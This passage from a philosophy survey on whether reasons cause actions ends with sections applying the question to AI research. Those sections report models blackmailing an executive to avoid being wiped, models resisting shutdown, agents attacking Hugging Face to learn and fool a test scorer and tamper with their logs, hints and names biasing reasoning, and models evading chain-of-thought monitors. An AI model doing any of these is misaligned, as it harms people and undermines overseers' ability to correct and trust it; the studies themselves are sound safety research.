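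If Stoutland is right, Sehon can't show that explanations by reasons are non-causal just by showing that they aren't part of physics. But Stoutland's idea of a cause can't answer Davidson as it stands. Because people have backup reasons, "derives from" has to mean something more than "wouldn't have happened without", and Stoutland doesn't say what that is.

### Facts about causes and facts about goals

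Guido Löhrer and Sehon replied to Davidson in their 2016 paper *The Davidsonian Challenge to the Non-Causalist*. They treat the challenge as an argument for causalism and think it leads to a stalemate. Löhrer gives the main points in his own article of the same year, using Mele's case of a man called Al.

Al wants to mow his lawn this week, and this morning is a convenient time. His neighbour also woke him recently by mowing at dawn, and he would like to get back at her. Suppose he mows this morning only for the convenience. A causalist will say that a causal fact makes this true, because Al's thoughts about his schedule caused him to mow and his resentment didn't. Löhrer and Sehon answer that a teleological fact makes it true, because Al directed his mowing at getting the job done at a convenient time. Without independent evidence, neither side can use its own kind of fact as an argument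 against the other. Löhrer and Sehon conclude that if Davidson's challenge is a problem for non-causalists, it is equally a problem for causalists.

One complaint is that we have less reason to accept unanalysed facts about directedness than unanalysed facts about causation. As Walden says, we put up with not being able to analyse causation because we can't understand the world without it, whereas Sehon asks us to accept directedness in addition. Sehon replies that causalism would be simpler only if causalists could reduce goals to causes, and they can't. This is a reasonable reply to those who promise a reduction. Davidson didn't promise one, but he had to leave "in the right way" unexplained, so his theory is less economical than it first appears.

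Still, the two sides are less evenly matched than Löhrer and Sehon suggest. If Al wasn't mowing out of resentment because his resentment didn't cause him to mow, we have learned something, since these are different facts. But saying that he directed his mowing at convenience and not at revenge nearly restates the fact we wanted to explain. Löhrer and Sehon may be right that nothing further explains it, but then they have given Davidson a reason to stop asking his question rather than an answer to it.

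### A perfect tie

Revenge and convenience might both fit everything we know about Al, including what he would have done if things had been different. Löhrer thinks this must be extremely rare, since some further circumstance will normally favour one of the goals. If none does, he says, the causalist is no better off than the teleologist. She can't read Al's mind or follow the causal chain from his brain to the mower, so she too has to look for the goal that makes the best sense of him.

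That is right about how we find out Al's reason, at least for now. But a causalist can say that one of the two thoughts was moving him even if nobody will ever know which. Sehon can say either that there is still a fact about which goal Al was pursuing, although it makes no difference to anything Al does or would do, or that there is no such fact. If he says the latter, he agrees with von Wright that once all the evidence is in there is nothing left to be right or wrong about. That would be hard to reconcile with the name he gives his view, "teleological realism".

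It is hard to describe a complete tie, though. If Al is mowing for revenge, he will probably glance up at his neighbour's window, and he will be disappointed if she comes out and thanks him for cutting the grass along her fence. If he is mowing because the morning is convenient, he won't mind. To remove this difference, we would have to suppose that he would glance up and be disappointed in either case. But a man who does that is hardly mowing just because the morning is convenient.

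## Why people so often do what they have reason to do

Davidson asked what connects a single action with one of the reasons for it. Capraru grants that Ginet, Wilson and Sehon have each given a plausible answer, but he also asks them about actions in general. If reasons don't cause actions, why do they predict them so well? People who run out of milk tend to buy some, and people who miss their friends tend to visit them. Nobody does everything she has reason to do, but if we know what someone wants and believes, we can predict what she will do far better than by guessing.

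We easily overlook that this needs explaining. Capraru remarks that many of us asked as children how cars move, but few asked how animals do. Similarly, we wonder why someone keeps putting off her tax return, but not why someone else has filled hers in.

The argument has a model in Hilary Putnam's defence of scientific realism, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Jerry Fodor defended the reality of beliefs and desires in the same way. Non-causalists such as Ginet and Sehon already agree that reasons are real, so Capraru aims the argument at their denial that reasons are causes:

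1. People often do what they have reason to do, and their reasons help us to predict it.
2. If reasons tend to cause the actions they favour, this is just what we should expect.
3. If reasons don't cause actions, it is an enormous coincidence, unless something else explains it.
4. Nobody has found a satisfactory explanation of another kind.
5. So, probably, reasons cause actions.

A forerunner, *Teleological explanation* (1988), held that generalisations about systematic human behaviour stop being intelligible once we deny that reasons are causes. The first step needs only loose generalisations. Davidson had little hope of precise laws here, but according to Stueber's *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes* (2019), he accepted loose ones, such as that people normally do a thing if they think it will get them something they want and value.

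Like Davidson's argument, this is an inference to the best explanation, and Capraru presents it as a new challenge, not a refutation. It supports basic causalism, though not quite for every action, since reasons could influence most of what people do even if someone occasionally acted for a reason that had no effect on her. Ginet would say that free actions are such exceptions, because he thinks they have no causes. But people's free choices seem to fit their reasons at least as well as their compulsive choices do, so the argument applies to free actions too.

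### Taking a reason away

A correlation doesn't always show that one thing causes the other. A barometer's reading drops before a storm, but moving the needle by hand won't cause a storm. This is why interventionists ask what would happen if we changed one thing and held the others fixed.

Capraru applies this test to Amelie. He thinks she would stay at home if we took away only her reason to see Carol. As with the yoghurt, an interventionist also has to keep her from thinking of her backup reason, seeing Steve. Her reason to see Carol then counts as a cause of the trip, but her reason to see Steve doesn't, because she would have gone without it.

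We can also intervene on many people at once. Suppose a supermarket tosses a coin each Thursday to decide whether to discount its avocados, and more customers come when there is a discount. The coin toss makes it very unlikely that some other factor causes both the discounts and the extra customers. Shops often rely on results like this. The experiment comes close to showing directly that a reason causes people to act if reasons are facts, as Dancy and Alvarez believe. If reasons are states of mind, it shows only that something which gives people a reason to come to the shop also causes them to come.

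Capraru thinks his argument works on any of the main theories of causation. On some, causation is just correlation of a suitable kind, so it is almost trivial that reasons cause actions. On others, causes produce their effects and so can explain why the two go together, as storm clouds explain storms.

The argument is more persuasive on theories of the second kind, because if causation is just correlation, calling reasons causes doesn't explain why people are so often rational. Capraru replies that particular actions can have an explanation even if the general pattern has none. This may be right, but it doesn't explain the general pattern, and that pattern was the supposed coincidence.

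### A fundamental fact about agents?

Wilson considered a closely related question, why people wouldn't do what they do if they lacked their reasons. He answered that it is "a fundamental fact about genuine agency" that someone who sees no objective in doing a thing won't even try. Capraru doubts that this is always true, since people sometimes behave absurdly, but his main objection is that Wilson's answer covers only half of the correlation. People also tend to do things when they have strong reasons to do them. If Ruth had left her glasses in the kitchen, she would probably have gone there.

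This second half doesn't look like a fundamental fact either. In Capraru's example, a man who hasn't slept eats a whole meringue pie that he meant to share with his dinner guests. The next day he has caught up on his sleep and eats sensibly. His sleep explains why he is rational on the second day.

Wilson might reply that being rational is part of being an agent. Davidson and Sehon both think that we can't attribute wants and beliefs to someone unless her behaviour largely fits them. If so, it is no more surprising that agents often do what they have reason to do than that clocks often tell the right time. But something keeps a clock accurate, and we don't learn what it is from the fact that a thing that never told the time wouldn't be a clock. We can likewise ask what keeps Amelie's behaviour consistent with her wants.

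Thompson and Fritts face the same difficulty. Someone can be making an omelette and fail because they have no eggs, yet people who are making omelettes reliably go and get eggs. Capraru asks what makes people's actions fit together into sensible wholes. Making an omelette can't have caused someone to get eggs, because most of the omelette-making hasn't happened yet.

Sehon accepts that each of these actions has a causal history, but he denies that the histories have anything in common that physical science could describe. Capraru answers that cognitive science might describe what they have in common even if physics can't. He compares this to natural selection, which works through such different physical processes that physics will probably never describe it in general terms, yet biologists don't conclude that some adaptations are basic facts without a causal history. This reply shows that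 a common description is possible, although nobody has given one yet.

### Something behind both

Perhaps reasons and actions go together because a third thing causes both, as low pressure causes the barometer reading and the storm. Leibniz, for example, held that God had arranged mind and body to run in parallel without either affecting the other. Capraru rejects such remote common causes as extravagant. But he admits that a closer one, perhaps some state cognitive scientists have yet to discover, would meet his challenge if it first produced our reasons and then the matching actions.

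We can't easily rule this out by experiment. We might tell Amelie that Carol has moved to Boston and watch her cancel the trip. But the news would presumably also alter any hidden state behind her wish, so the result would be the same whether the wish or the hidden state had been causing her to act. The suggestion may not help non-causalists much, though. If her wanting to see Carol consists in the hidden state, this is McLaughlin's view that the causes of actions are whatever underlies our reasons, and he counts explanations by reasons as causal. Non-causalists would need a state that produces the wish and the trip separately, and there is no evidence of one.

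Another possibility is that intentions cause actions. Ruth's intention to get her glasses causes her to go into the bedroom, and she formed the intention in the light of her reasons. This wouldn't help Ginet with free actions, but a less strict non-causalist could accept it. Capraru objects that we would then have the same problem explaining why people's intentions fit their reasons. "In the light of" is a metaphor. If it means that reasons cause intentions, then reasons cause actions by way of intentions, and basic causalism is true. If it means something else, the fit between people's intentions and their reasons is still a coincidence.

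This is a good objection to anyone who rejects basic causalism. O'Connor is better placed than Ginet, because he thinks reasons give people tendencies to act, though the agent decides which tendency to follow. Tendencies could explain why people usually do what they have reason to do. But they are also a kind of causal influence, so O'Connor meets the challenge by moving towards the view it was meant to support.

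### From basic to essential causalism

Suppose someone now accepts that operative reasons cause actions but denies that this is what makes them operative. She might say that Ruth's desire for her glasses caused her to go in, but that it was her reason because of what she intended. Capraru calls this position accidental causalism, and he has a second argument against it:

1. Something makes a reason the one on which a person acts. Call it the reason selector.
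2. The reason on which a person acts also causes her action, as accidental causalists agree.
3. So wherever the reason selector is present, causation is present too.
4. If the reason selector is something other than causation, we need to know why the two always go together. If it *is* causation, there is nothing to explain.

This argument is much weaker than the first, because two things can go together without being the same. Animals with hearts have kidneys, and biologists can explain why without identifying hearts with kidneys. An accidental causalist can also offer an explanation. Ruth's desire for her glasses normally affects what she does by leading her to form an intention to get them. If the content of the intention is the reason selector, it will usually pick out the desire that caused her action.

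A wish can also cause behaviour without being a reason for which the person acts, as the climber's wish to be rid of the weight did when it caused his hands to slip. Capraru recognises that essential causalists need to exclude such cases, but he leaves that task to others. Until somebody completes it, his second argument shows at most that operative reasons are among the causes of action. An answer to Davidson like Ginet's could therefore still be right, provided it drops Ginet's claim that free actions have no causes.

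### A nice holiday in Dublin

Some philosophers would say that Capraru has misunderstood what explanations by reasons are for. In *Why Reasons May Not be Causes* (1995), Tanney argued that Davidson had given no positive reason for bringing causes into such explanations. In *Reasons as non-causal, context-placing explanations* (2009), she revived the Wittgensteinian view that explanations by reasons work by putting an action in a context where it makes sense. On this view, they don't report causal relations between items inside us that words like "belief" and "desire" supposedly name. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she adds in a later essay that our explanations are often much richer than a pairing of a belief with a desire.

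Giuseppina D'Oro, who co-edited the anniversary collection on Davidson's paper, defends a similar view. The main example in D'Oro (2019), *On an imaginary dialogue between a causalist and an anti-causalist*, is her trip to a conference in Dublin. The conference was about the nature of philosophy, one of her favourite subjects, and she had always wanted to see Dublin. Her partner Mark, who had been doing the school run in Stoke-on-Trent, asked whether she had had a nice holiday.

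On D'Oro's view, Mark wants to know which reason makes the most sense of her trip, given the kind of person she is, not which thought set her body moving towards the airport. He can ask whether she would have gone if the conference had been at a hotel next to Milan's Malpensa airport. Once he has decided which reason makes the most sense, there is nothing further to find out about causes. Similarly, if Maria cycles to work, belongs to the Green Party and recycles diligently, we can reasonably conclude that she cycles for the environment and not to lose weight.

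Capraru first objects that this makes people far too rational. If the operative reason is always the one that makes the best sense of the action, then everybody always acts for the best of reasons, and nobody is ever weak-willed. This objection isn't quite fair, because D'Oro asks which reason makes the most sense of what someone did, not whether she should have done it. A man who has resolved to stop drinking may pour himself another whisky to cheer himself up. Given what we know about him, that reason can make the most sense of what he did, even though he thinks he had better reasons not to drink.

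His second objection, about prediction, is harder to answer. If we constructed people's reasons only afterwards, to make sense of what they had done, it would be no surprise that reasons and actions match. But we can often predict what someone will do from her reasons. One could suggest that people deliberately act in ways they can later make sense of. Capraru replies that their wish to make sense of themselves would then be a reason that predicts what they do, and it couldn't be just another construction.

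D'Oro holds that reasons work the same way before and after an action. In both cases they "command" it as the rational thing to do. This explains why the same reason can figure in Maria's planning and in our later account of her action, but not why she so often does what her reasons command. Soldiers sometimes ignore commands, so when a whole regiment turns left on command, we assume that hearing the command helped cause the turn.

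Capraru argues that D'Oro can't simply leave it to others to explain why people so often do what they have reason to do. He allows that a geologist needn't explain why carnivores have claws, but if her theory made it a cosmic coincidence that they do, that would count against the theory. Similarly, the sense-making view avoids this objection if it is neutral about whether reasons are also causes, but not if it denies that they are, as he takes both Tanney and D'Oro to do.

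### Nelson on deck

Capraru's third objection concerns moral judgement. We judge a killing differently depending on whether the killer acted from greed, jealousy or need. If the motive is whatever makes the best sense of the killing to an interpreter, two jurors who know different things about the killer could assign different motives without either being wrong. A defender can answer that the juror who knows more has the better interpretation. This answer works for most trials, but not for cases where nobody will ever have the decisive evidence.

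D'Oro's dialogue contains a case of this kind. At Trafalgar, Admiral Nelson went on deck in full uniform and shining medals, and somebody shot him. Historians have suggested that he wanted a glorious death, that he couldn't face a scandal at home, or that he was reckless. Suppose that in fact he had briefly lost his memory and thought he was going for a stroll in the park, but spoke to nobody, so no one could ever find out. It seems obvious that this could be the true explanation. Mele complains that the sense-making view treats real people like characters in a novel, about whom there is nothing to find out beyond what the author wrote.

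D'Oro doesn't deny that Nelson had real thoughts, but she replies that they don't determine which explanation is correct, because explaining an action means showing it to be reasonable, not describing a psychological process. If two explanations make equally good sense, she accepts that there may be no fact about which is right. In her view, causes can't settle the tie because they belong to a different kind of explanation.

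This is her best reply, since it explains why no amount of information about causes would satisfy her. But when we ask why Nelson went on deck, we seem to be asking for more than what could be said in favor of going. If he thought he was in the park, the story about glory is false, however well it suits him. D'Oro could avoid this result by requiring the explanation to also fit what Nelson would have told an officer who stopped him. But she would then have to let facts about his state of mind settle the matter after all.

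### Explaining why something happened

Child (2020), in *Economics, Agency, and Causal Explanation*, tries to say more exactly what the sense-making view leaves out. He agrees that many explanations aren't causal. In football, for example, a striker is offside because of where she and the defenders are standing when a teammate passes to her. Someone may think the British Museum should return the Parthenon Marbles because Athens would be a better place to display them, not because the museum damaged them by careless cleaning in the 1930s. Here too there are several reasons, and one of them is *the* reason, but it doesn't cause anything.

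In Child's view, that is because we are explaining why returning the Marbles would be right, not why anything happened. If the museum did return them and we asked why, we would be asking about an event, and he holds that any explanation of why an event occurred must be causal. Some philosophers, including Dancy, say that acting for a reason is a basic relation that nobody can analyse. Child can accept this and add that the relation is causal. His view is therefore a form of conceptual causalism that doesn't depend on solving the problem of the climber.

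Some explanations of why things happen don't seem to cite causes. If a father tries to share thirteen chocolates equally among three children without cutting any, he will fail because thirteen isn't divisible by three. That fact explains his failure by making success impossible. But D'Oro's reasons for going to Dublin didn't make it impossible for her to stay in Stoke-on-Trent, so they can't explain her going in that way.

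Neither side is likely to persuade the other with examples like these. In her 2011 paper on "the philosophical battle and the meta-philosophical war", D'Oro argued that causalism owes its success less to its arguments than to a change in what philosophers think philosophy is for. The older conception limits philosophers to describing the concepts we already use, while the newer one lets them revise those concepts. This difference may explain why the two sides find different questions natural, but it doesn't answer Capraru's question, because the fact that reasons predict actions needs an explanation on either conception.

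### Two attempts at peace

Queloz tries to combine the main claims of both sides. He agrees with Wittgenstein that reasons are not causes, because they are *what* we believe or want, not our believing or wanting it. He also agrees with Davidson that explanations by reasons are causal, on much the same ground as Child, because they tell us why something happened.

He combines the two by distinguishing narrow from wide causal explanation. A narrow explanation names the cause, or an earlier step leading to it, as when we say that the ice melted because somebody opened the fridge door. A wide explanation mentions only a feature of the situation that helps us see why the cause had its effect. For example, "She crashed because she was drunk" is a good causal explanation even if we don't know what happened just before the crash.

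Queloz applies this to a story Wittgenstein told about walking by a river with his student James Taylor, who suddenly stretched out an arm and pushed him in. Taylor may have been pointing out a church steeple. Suppose he was, and that he did it because he thought Wittgenstein would like it and wanted to please him. The fact that he thought and wanted this explains why noticing the steeple caused him to stretch out his arm, but what he thought and wanted is not itself a cause.

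Strictly speaking, this gives up basic causalism, since reasons themselves cause nothing. One can still hold a looser version, on which having a reason is relevant to what causes the action, and Capraru is willing to describe his own view in similar terms. One can also still hold conceptual causalism if "causal explanation" is taken in its wide sense. But Queloz rejects essential causalism. He thinks a reason can be operative because of its place in the whole pattern of what the agent says, does and gives weight to, and that this can be explained without mentioning causes.

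He probably cannot do without essential causalism so easily. Suppose the driver was tired as well as drunk, but crashed only because she was drunk. Since both features were present, drunkenness is the explanation because it, and not tiredness, affected how she reacted to the bend. Amelie likewise wants to see both Carol and Steve. If "because she wanted to see Carol" is a wide causal explanation, then her desire to see Carol, and not her desire to see Steve, must have helped the news about Chicago cause her to go there. That is a causal difference between her two reasons, which Davidson said there had to be.

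*Action explanation and its presuppositions* (2018) offers a different account, on which people who ask for someone's reason already take it for granted that her state of mind caused her action. They learn from the answer what made the action reasonable from her point of view. So the explanation presupposes a cause, but the cause does none of the explaining. Similarly, if I ask which of your brothers lives in Leeds, I take it for granted that you have brothers, and you don't inform me of this by answering "Tom".

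This does not undermine basic causalism, because a question that takes causes for granted would be misplaced if there were none. It does conflict with conceptual causalism as Davidson stated it, since explanation by reasons is then not a kind of causal explanation. That is not a problem for Capraru, who leaves conceptual causalism open. He suggests that we may think of a reason only as making sense of an action and *somehow* accounting for how it came about, and that we would need further reflection to discover that it does so by causing the action.

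Whether essential causalism survives depends on exactly what people take for granted. If they assume only that something in Amelie's mind caused her to go to Chicago, the assumption doesn't distinguish Carol from Steve. If they assume that whichever reason she acted on was the cause, then someone who hears that she went to see Carol also learns which of her wishes caused the trip, just as someone who hears "Tom" learns that one of your brothers is called Tom.

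## Finding the operative reason of an AI system: three investigations

Capraru's test, which removes one reason and leaves the others in place, is only a thought experiment in Amelie's case, because nobody can return her to the morning she bought her ticket. Researchers can come much closer to running the test on a language model, a computer program that has learned from a huge amount of text how to continue any text it receives. The model writes a word or part of a word at a time, choosing partly at random among the more likely continuations, so the same starting text can lead to different results. Researchers can run it a hundred times from the same point, change one sentence, and run it a hundred more times.

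Many models also write a chain of thought, text in which they work towards an answer or action before giving it. When a model does something alarming, people look there to find out why. But a chain of thought may mention several considerations in favour of the action, some of which may have made no difference. Researchers already argue about which of several motives explains a model's behaviour, though it is a further question whether such a system is an agent that acts for reasons.

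### Does the sentence about survival matter?

In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic devised a scenario in which a model plays an AI system that handles a firm's email. In one version, the system is called Alex, and according to the emails the firm will wipe it at five o'clock and replace it with a system that suits the firm's new strategy. Kyle, the only executive who can stop the wipe, is having an affair and is desperate to keep it secret. Some models respond by threatening to reveal the affair.

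More than one consideration favours the threat. It might save Alex from the wipe, help the employees who want to keep the system, or protect the firm's old strategy, to which Alex is committed according to the emails. Some chains of thought include declarations such as "My primary goal is survival", which could be read as evidence that the model threatened Kyle in order to survive.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this with four models in *Thought Branches*. They collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each model. For each sentence in these chains, they kept only the text before it and had the model write 100 new continuations. Another language model sorted the resulting emails into six kinds, ranging from explicit blackmail to acceptance of the shutdown. It also labelled each sentence in the chains by its function, such as assessing the situation, finding leverage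 over Kyle, planning, or asserting the importance of survival.

To measure how much a sentence S matters, they compared what happens when the chain contains S with what happens when the model writes something different in its place:

importance(S) = D(P_without ‖ P_with)

P_with gives the probability of each of the six outcomes with the sentence present, and P_without gives their probabilities when a sentence with a different meaning replaces it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. It is a sum over all the outcomes a:

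D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × log(P(a) / Q(a))

The sum is zero when P and Q are the same. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two outcomes, and that a model blackmails Kyle half the time when its chain of thought contains a certain sentence. If it blackmails him 20 per cent of the time without the sentence, the importance is about 0.19 (using natural logarithms). If it blackmails him 47 per cent of the time without the sentence, the importance is about 0.002.

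This measure has the same weakness as the simple counterfactual test, which went wrong over the shopper's yoghurt. A model that doesn't declare in its tenth sentence that it must survive may well declare it in its twelfth. The outcome could then stay the same even if the idea was what produced it. Macar and colleagues dealt with this by removing an idea repeatedly:

1. They deleted the sentence and let the model continue from that point.
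2. They looked in the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one.
3. If it was close enough to count as the same idea, they deleted that sentence too and let the model continue from there.
4. They went on until the idea no longer came back.

They call the number of rounds that an idea survives its resilience. They then calculated a stricter measure of importance, using only continuations in which nothing similar to S appears at any later point:

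importance++(S) = D(P_without S or anything like it ‖ P_with)

Every kind of sentence seemed about equally important on the simple measure, but not on the stricter one. There, declarations about survival had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. They also had the lowest resilience, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds. Sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing Kyle and threatening to reveal the affair, were more important.

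A further experiment counts against the suspicion that no declaration matters because models simply ignore what they have written. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical worry or suggested an alternative. Sentences that the researchers wrote themselves or borrowed from other chains had little effect on whether the model went on to blackmail Kyle. The effect was much larger when they sampled from the model until it produced a sentence with the right meaning at the right point, and in some cases this eliminated the blackmail. Sentences about survival had almost no effect however the researchers obtained them.

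This is good evidence against the explanation that models talk themselves into blackmail by declaring that they must survive. It is much weaker evidence about whether survival was the operative reason, because the researchers varied only the chain of thought, and every run included the email announcing the wipe. A woman running out of a burning building might mutter "I must get out". She would run just as fast if she kept quiet, but she is still running in order to get out.

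The importance of planning sentences isn't evidence of a different reason either. One of the study's examples is a plan to threaten Kyle unless he cancels the wipe, and the aim of that plan is to stop the wipe. It is also unsurprising that removing a plan to blackmail someone affects whether blackmail follows.

Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and don't think it settles whether models try to preserve themselves. But they find it suggestive, because a model in a complicated situation usually has to write down its goals to reason about them, so a goal that mattered should leave some trace in the text. This argument is reasonable, but the threat of the wipe was already in the emails, so the model had less need to repeat it.

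Lynch and colleagues had already run a more direct test by changing the emails. In one version they gave the model no particular goal, and the emails stated that its replacement would have the same priorities. Most of the models they tested still resorted to blackmail. Protecting the old strategy can't have been the reason in that version, since nothing threatened it. But the researchers could not say how far the models were pursuing survival for its own sake. Some may have wrongly inferred that the firm would be better off keeping them, and some distrusted the emails' description of the replacement.

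### An influence that goes unmentioned

A chain of thought can also leave out something that does affect the answer. Macar and colleagues studied this by adding a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and found 40 questions on which the model chose the hinted answer at least ten percentage points more often when given the hint. For each of these, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor.

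The researchers cut each of these chains of reasoning off after its first sentence, after its second, and so on. They attached each piece to the same question *without* the hint and had the model finish it 100 times. The longer the piece, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, which would not have happened if the hint had affected only the final choice.

The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence accounted for it. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a reconsideration, appeared 30 per cent less often when the question came with a hint.

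People often say that in such cases the model settles on an answer first and makes up an argument for it afterwards. If so, it resembles the people who explained why they had chosen a photograph they hadn't chosen. Macar and colleagues prefer the term "nudged reasoning". On their view, the model does reason its way to the answer, but the hint biases the steps. They point out that such hints fail to change a model's answer more than 80 per cent of the time, which would be odd if models simply adopted the professor's answer and then defended it.

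The experiment rules out that the hint bypassed the reasoning in these cases, but it doesn't show whether the professor's opinion was one of the model's reasons. A student who trusts her professor may treat his opinion as evidence, which makes it one of her reasons for her answer even if she never mentions it. The hint could instead work like the position of the stockings, which affected what shoppers chose without seeming to them to count in favour of anything. The gradual increase fits both possibilities. Because the researchers selected the chains by hand, the results show how an unmentioned hint can work but not how often one does.

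Something similar happened when they had a small model decide whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. They changed only the name on each résumé, to suggest that the candidate was Black or white, and male or female. The text that models produce when making such decisions almost never refers to race or sex. It does include other remarks, such as that the candidate is overqualified, and these made the model more likely to refuse an interview.

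Remarks that favoured an interview tended to appear slightly more often for names suggesting a Black woman than for names suggesting a white man. On average, the choice of remarks statistically accounted for 77.5 per cent of the difference in decisions between these two groups, though the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. Suppose the model's stated reason for rejecting a man is that he is overqualified. His being overqualified may really have led to the rejection, but the stated reason would be incomplete, because his name helps to explain why the model brought it up.

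### Finishing the task or staying on

Research on shutdown has changed the model's situation and left its reasoning alone, the reverse of what the blackmail study did. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI, reported that some models interfere with a mechanism that is about to shut them down. In its experiments, a model is solving easy maths problems when it receives a warning that asking for the next problem will trigger a shutdown. A model that resists may be trying to finish the problems, as instructed, or to survive.

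A team at Google DeepMind tried to separate these explanations using the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times. While problems remained, they counted the model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next one, so even a harmless delay counted as resistance.

| Version of the experiment | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| The instructions do not mention a shutdown | 7% |
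| The instructions tell the model to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The instructions give allowing a shutdown priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model also learns that its operators will wipe and replace it | 100% |
| The shutdown request comes only after the model has finished its task | 100% |

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time when the team ran the last three versions 500 times each. The team concluded that the resistance came from unclear instructions rather than a drive to survive. Gemini's chains of thought supported this conclusion. When Gemini didn't comply despite instructions to allow a shutdown, it wrote that it needed to complete its task, or at least not lose its progress.

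The results with clearer instructions are weaker evidence than they look. Telling the model that allowing a shutdown comes first gives it a new reason to comply, which may outweigh whatever reason it had for resisting. If the police order Anna to stop hoovering and she stops, we learn that neither her wish to save time nor her wish to annoy the man next door was strong enough to make her defy the police, but we don't learn which one she was acting on. Similarly, these results rule out a desire to survive that outweighs clear instructions, but not a weaker one.

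The new wording also told Gemini to keep asking for problems. The team added this because Gemini had sometimes stopped responding, apparently because it took this to be the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from explaining what compliance involved.

The final version is more informative because it removes one reason and leaves the other. Once the model has finished the problems, they no longer give it a reason to keep running, but a desire to survive would be as good a reason as before. Offering to deliver Bob's petrol but not his drink is the same kind of test. Gemini always complied, so a desire to survive was not enough on its own to make it resist. Such a desire might still have contributed while the task was unfinished, or have been a backup reason that would take effect only in the right circumstances.

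The question "Was it trying to finish or to survive?" may also be misleading, because a model could be trying to do both. Anscombe's man moves his arm in order to pump, and pumps in order to poison the people in the house. In the same way, a model might resist a shutdown in order to keep running, and keep running in order to finish its problems. Some AI safety researchers worry more about this possibility than about an innate drive to survive, because a system needs to keep running to achieve almost any goal. The DeepMind results count against survival as an end in itself but fit well with survival as a means.

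In Palisade's larger study, which covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not always end it. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials even when explicitly told not to. Models were also less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight, so this result is some evidence against the view that models resist only because they don't know which instruction comes first.

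Some of the disagreement is about the wording of the instructions. When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's clearer instructions in its own experiment, they worked less well than the team's own. Palisade counted only successful interference as resistance, whereas the DeepMind team counted any delay, so the difference in counting can't explain why Palisade found more resistance. A more likely explanation is that Palisade tested many more models and found large differences between them, so what holds for Gemini, o3 and o4-mini may not hold for the rest.

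The DeepMind team thinks that a strong drive to survive would not be so sensitive to wording, but it accepts that models may have a mild preference for staying on. Palisade's figures don't establish such a preference, because a model could disobey an explicit instruction just because it gives too much weight to finishing its task.

Neither group can rule out a third motive, passing a test. When the instructions didn't mention a shutdown beforehand, Gemini failed to comply in some runs, and in 33 per cent of those it raised the possibility in its chain of thought that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. When the instructions told it to allow a shutdown, it failed much less often, but it raised this possibility in 89 per cent of those failures. A model that takes the message for a puzzle may resist because it thinks its user wants the puzzle solved.

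### A hundred agents and their motives

Investigators of a real incident often have only the record of what happened. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models were taking a test of their hacking skills when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' transcripts with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem to have been mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The obvious rival explanation is that they wanted to steal the answers.

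The evidence comes largely from the agents' chains of thought. The investigators had other AI agents label every motive that appeared in the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, but 89 also showed an interest in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts, and 66 in gaining tools or access that the agents could share. Smaller numbers were exploring opportunistically, carrying out an assignment from another agent or helping their peers.

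Most of the agents had both main motives, in the sense that both appeared in their reasoning. To find the operative one, the analysis also assigned each agent a primary motive. For about 60 agents it was learning about the scorer, and for about 30 it was finding solutions or other agents' records. METR warns that the two were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want the records to learn about the scorer.

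The circumstances support the main finding. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so they had little to gain from looking for one. The attack also grew out of a joint effort to understand and deceive the scorer. This is the sort of evidence von Wright and Sehon rely on, and it makes it unlikely that most of the agents were simply trying to get the answers.

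However, the investigators didn't vary anything. They could not have rerun the main model with one motive removed, because OpenAI had withdrawn it and they had no access. They also had no time to check the labels carefully. The labelling agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as had about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so it may have accepted that agent's account of itself too easily.

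Many of the agents were eager to tamper with the records of their actions, but they showed little interest in manipulating their chains of thought. This counts in favour of the chains of thought, because it makes deliberate concealment less likely. It doesn't rule out influences that never appeared in them, like the professor's hint.

A trained habit of joining in is a plausible candidate for such an influence. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. More than 90 per cent of the agents that had already been in contact with one another for some hours soon joined the attack, although many had no clear idea how it would help them and only hoped to find something useful. Such a habit might explain much of what they did, even though only 21 of the 100 chains of thought mentioned helping others. METR did not investigate this possibility.

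### When the reasoning leaves no text

METR could identify motives in this way only because the agents had written so much. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically have one AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The institute's researchers now think this method is becoming less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

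One of these properties is that models need to write in order to solve hard problems. The institute tested this with maths problems, and *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives the figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their chains of thought when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this without an instruction.

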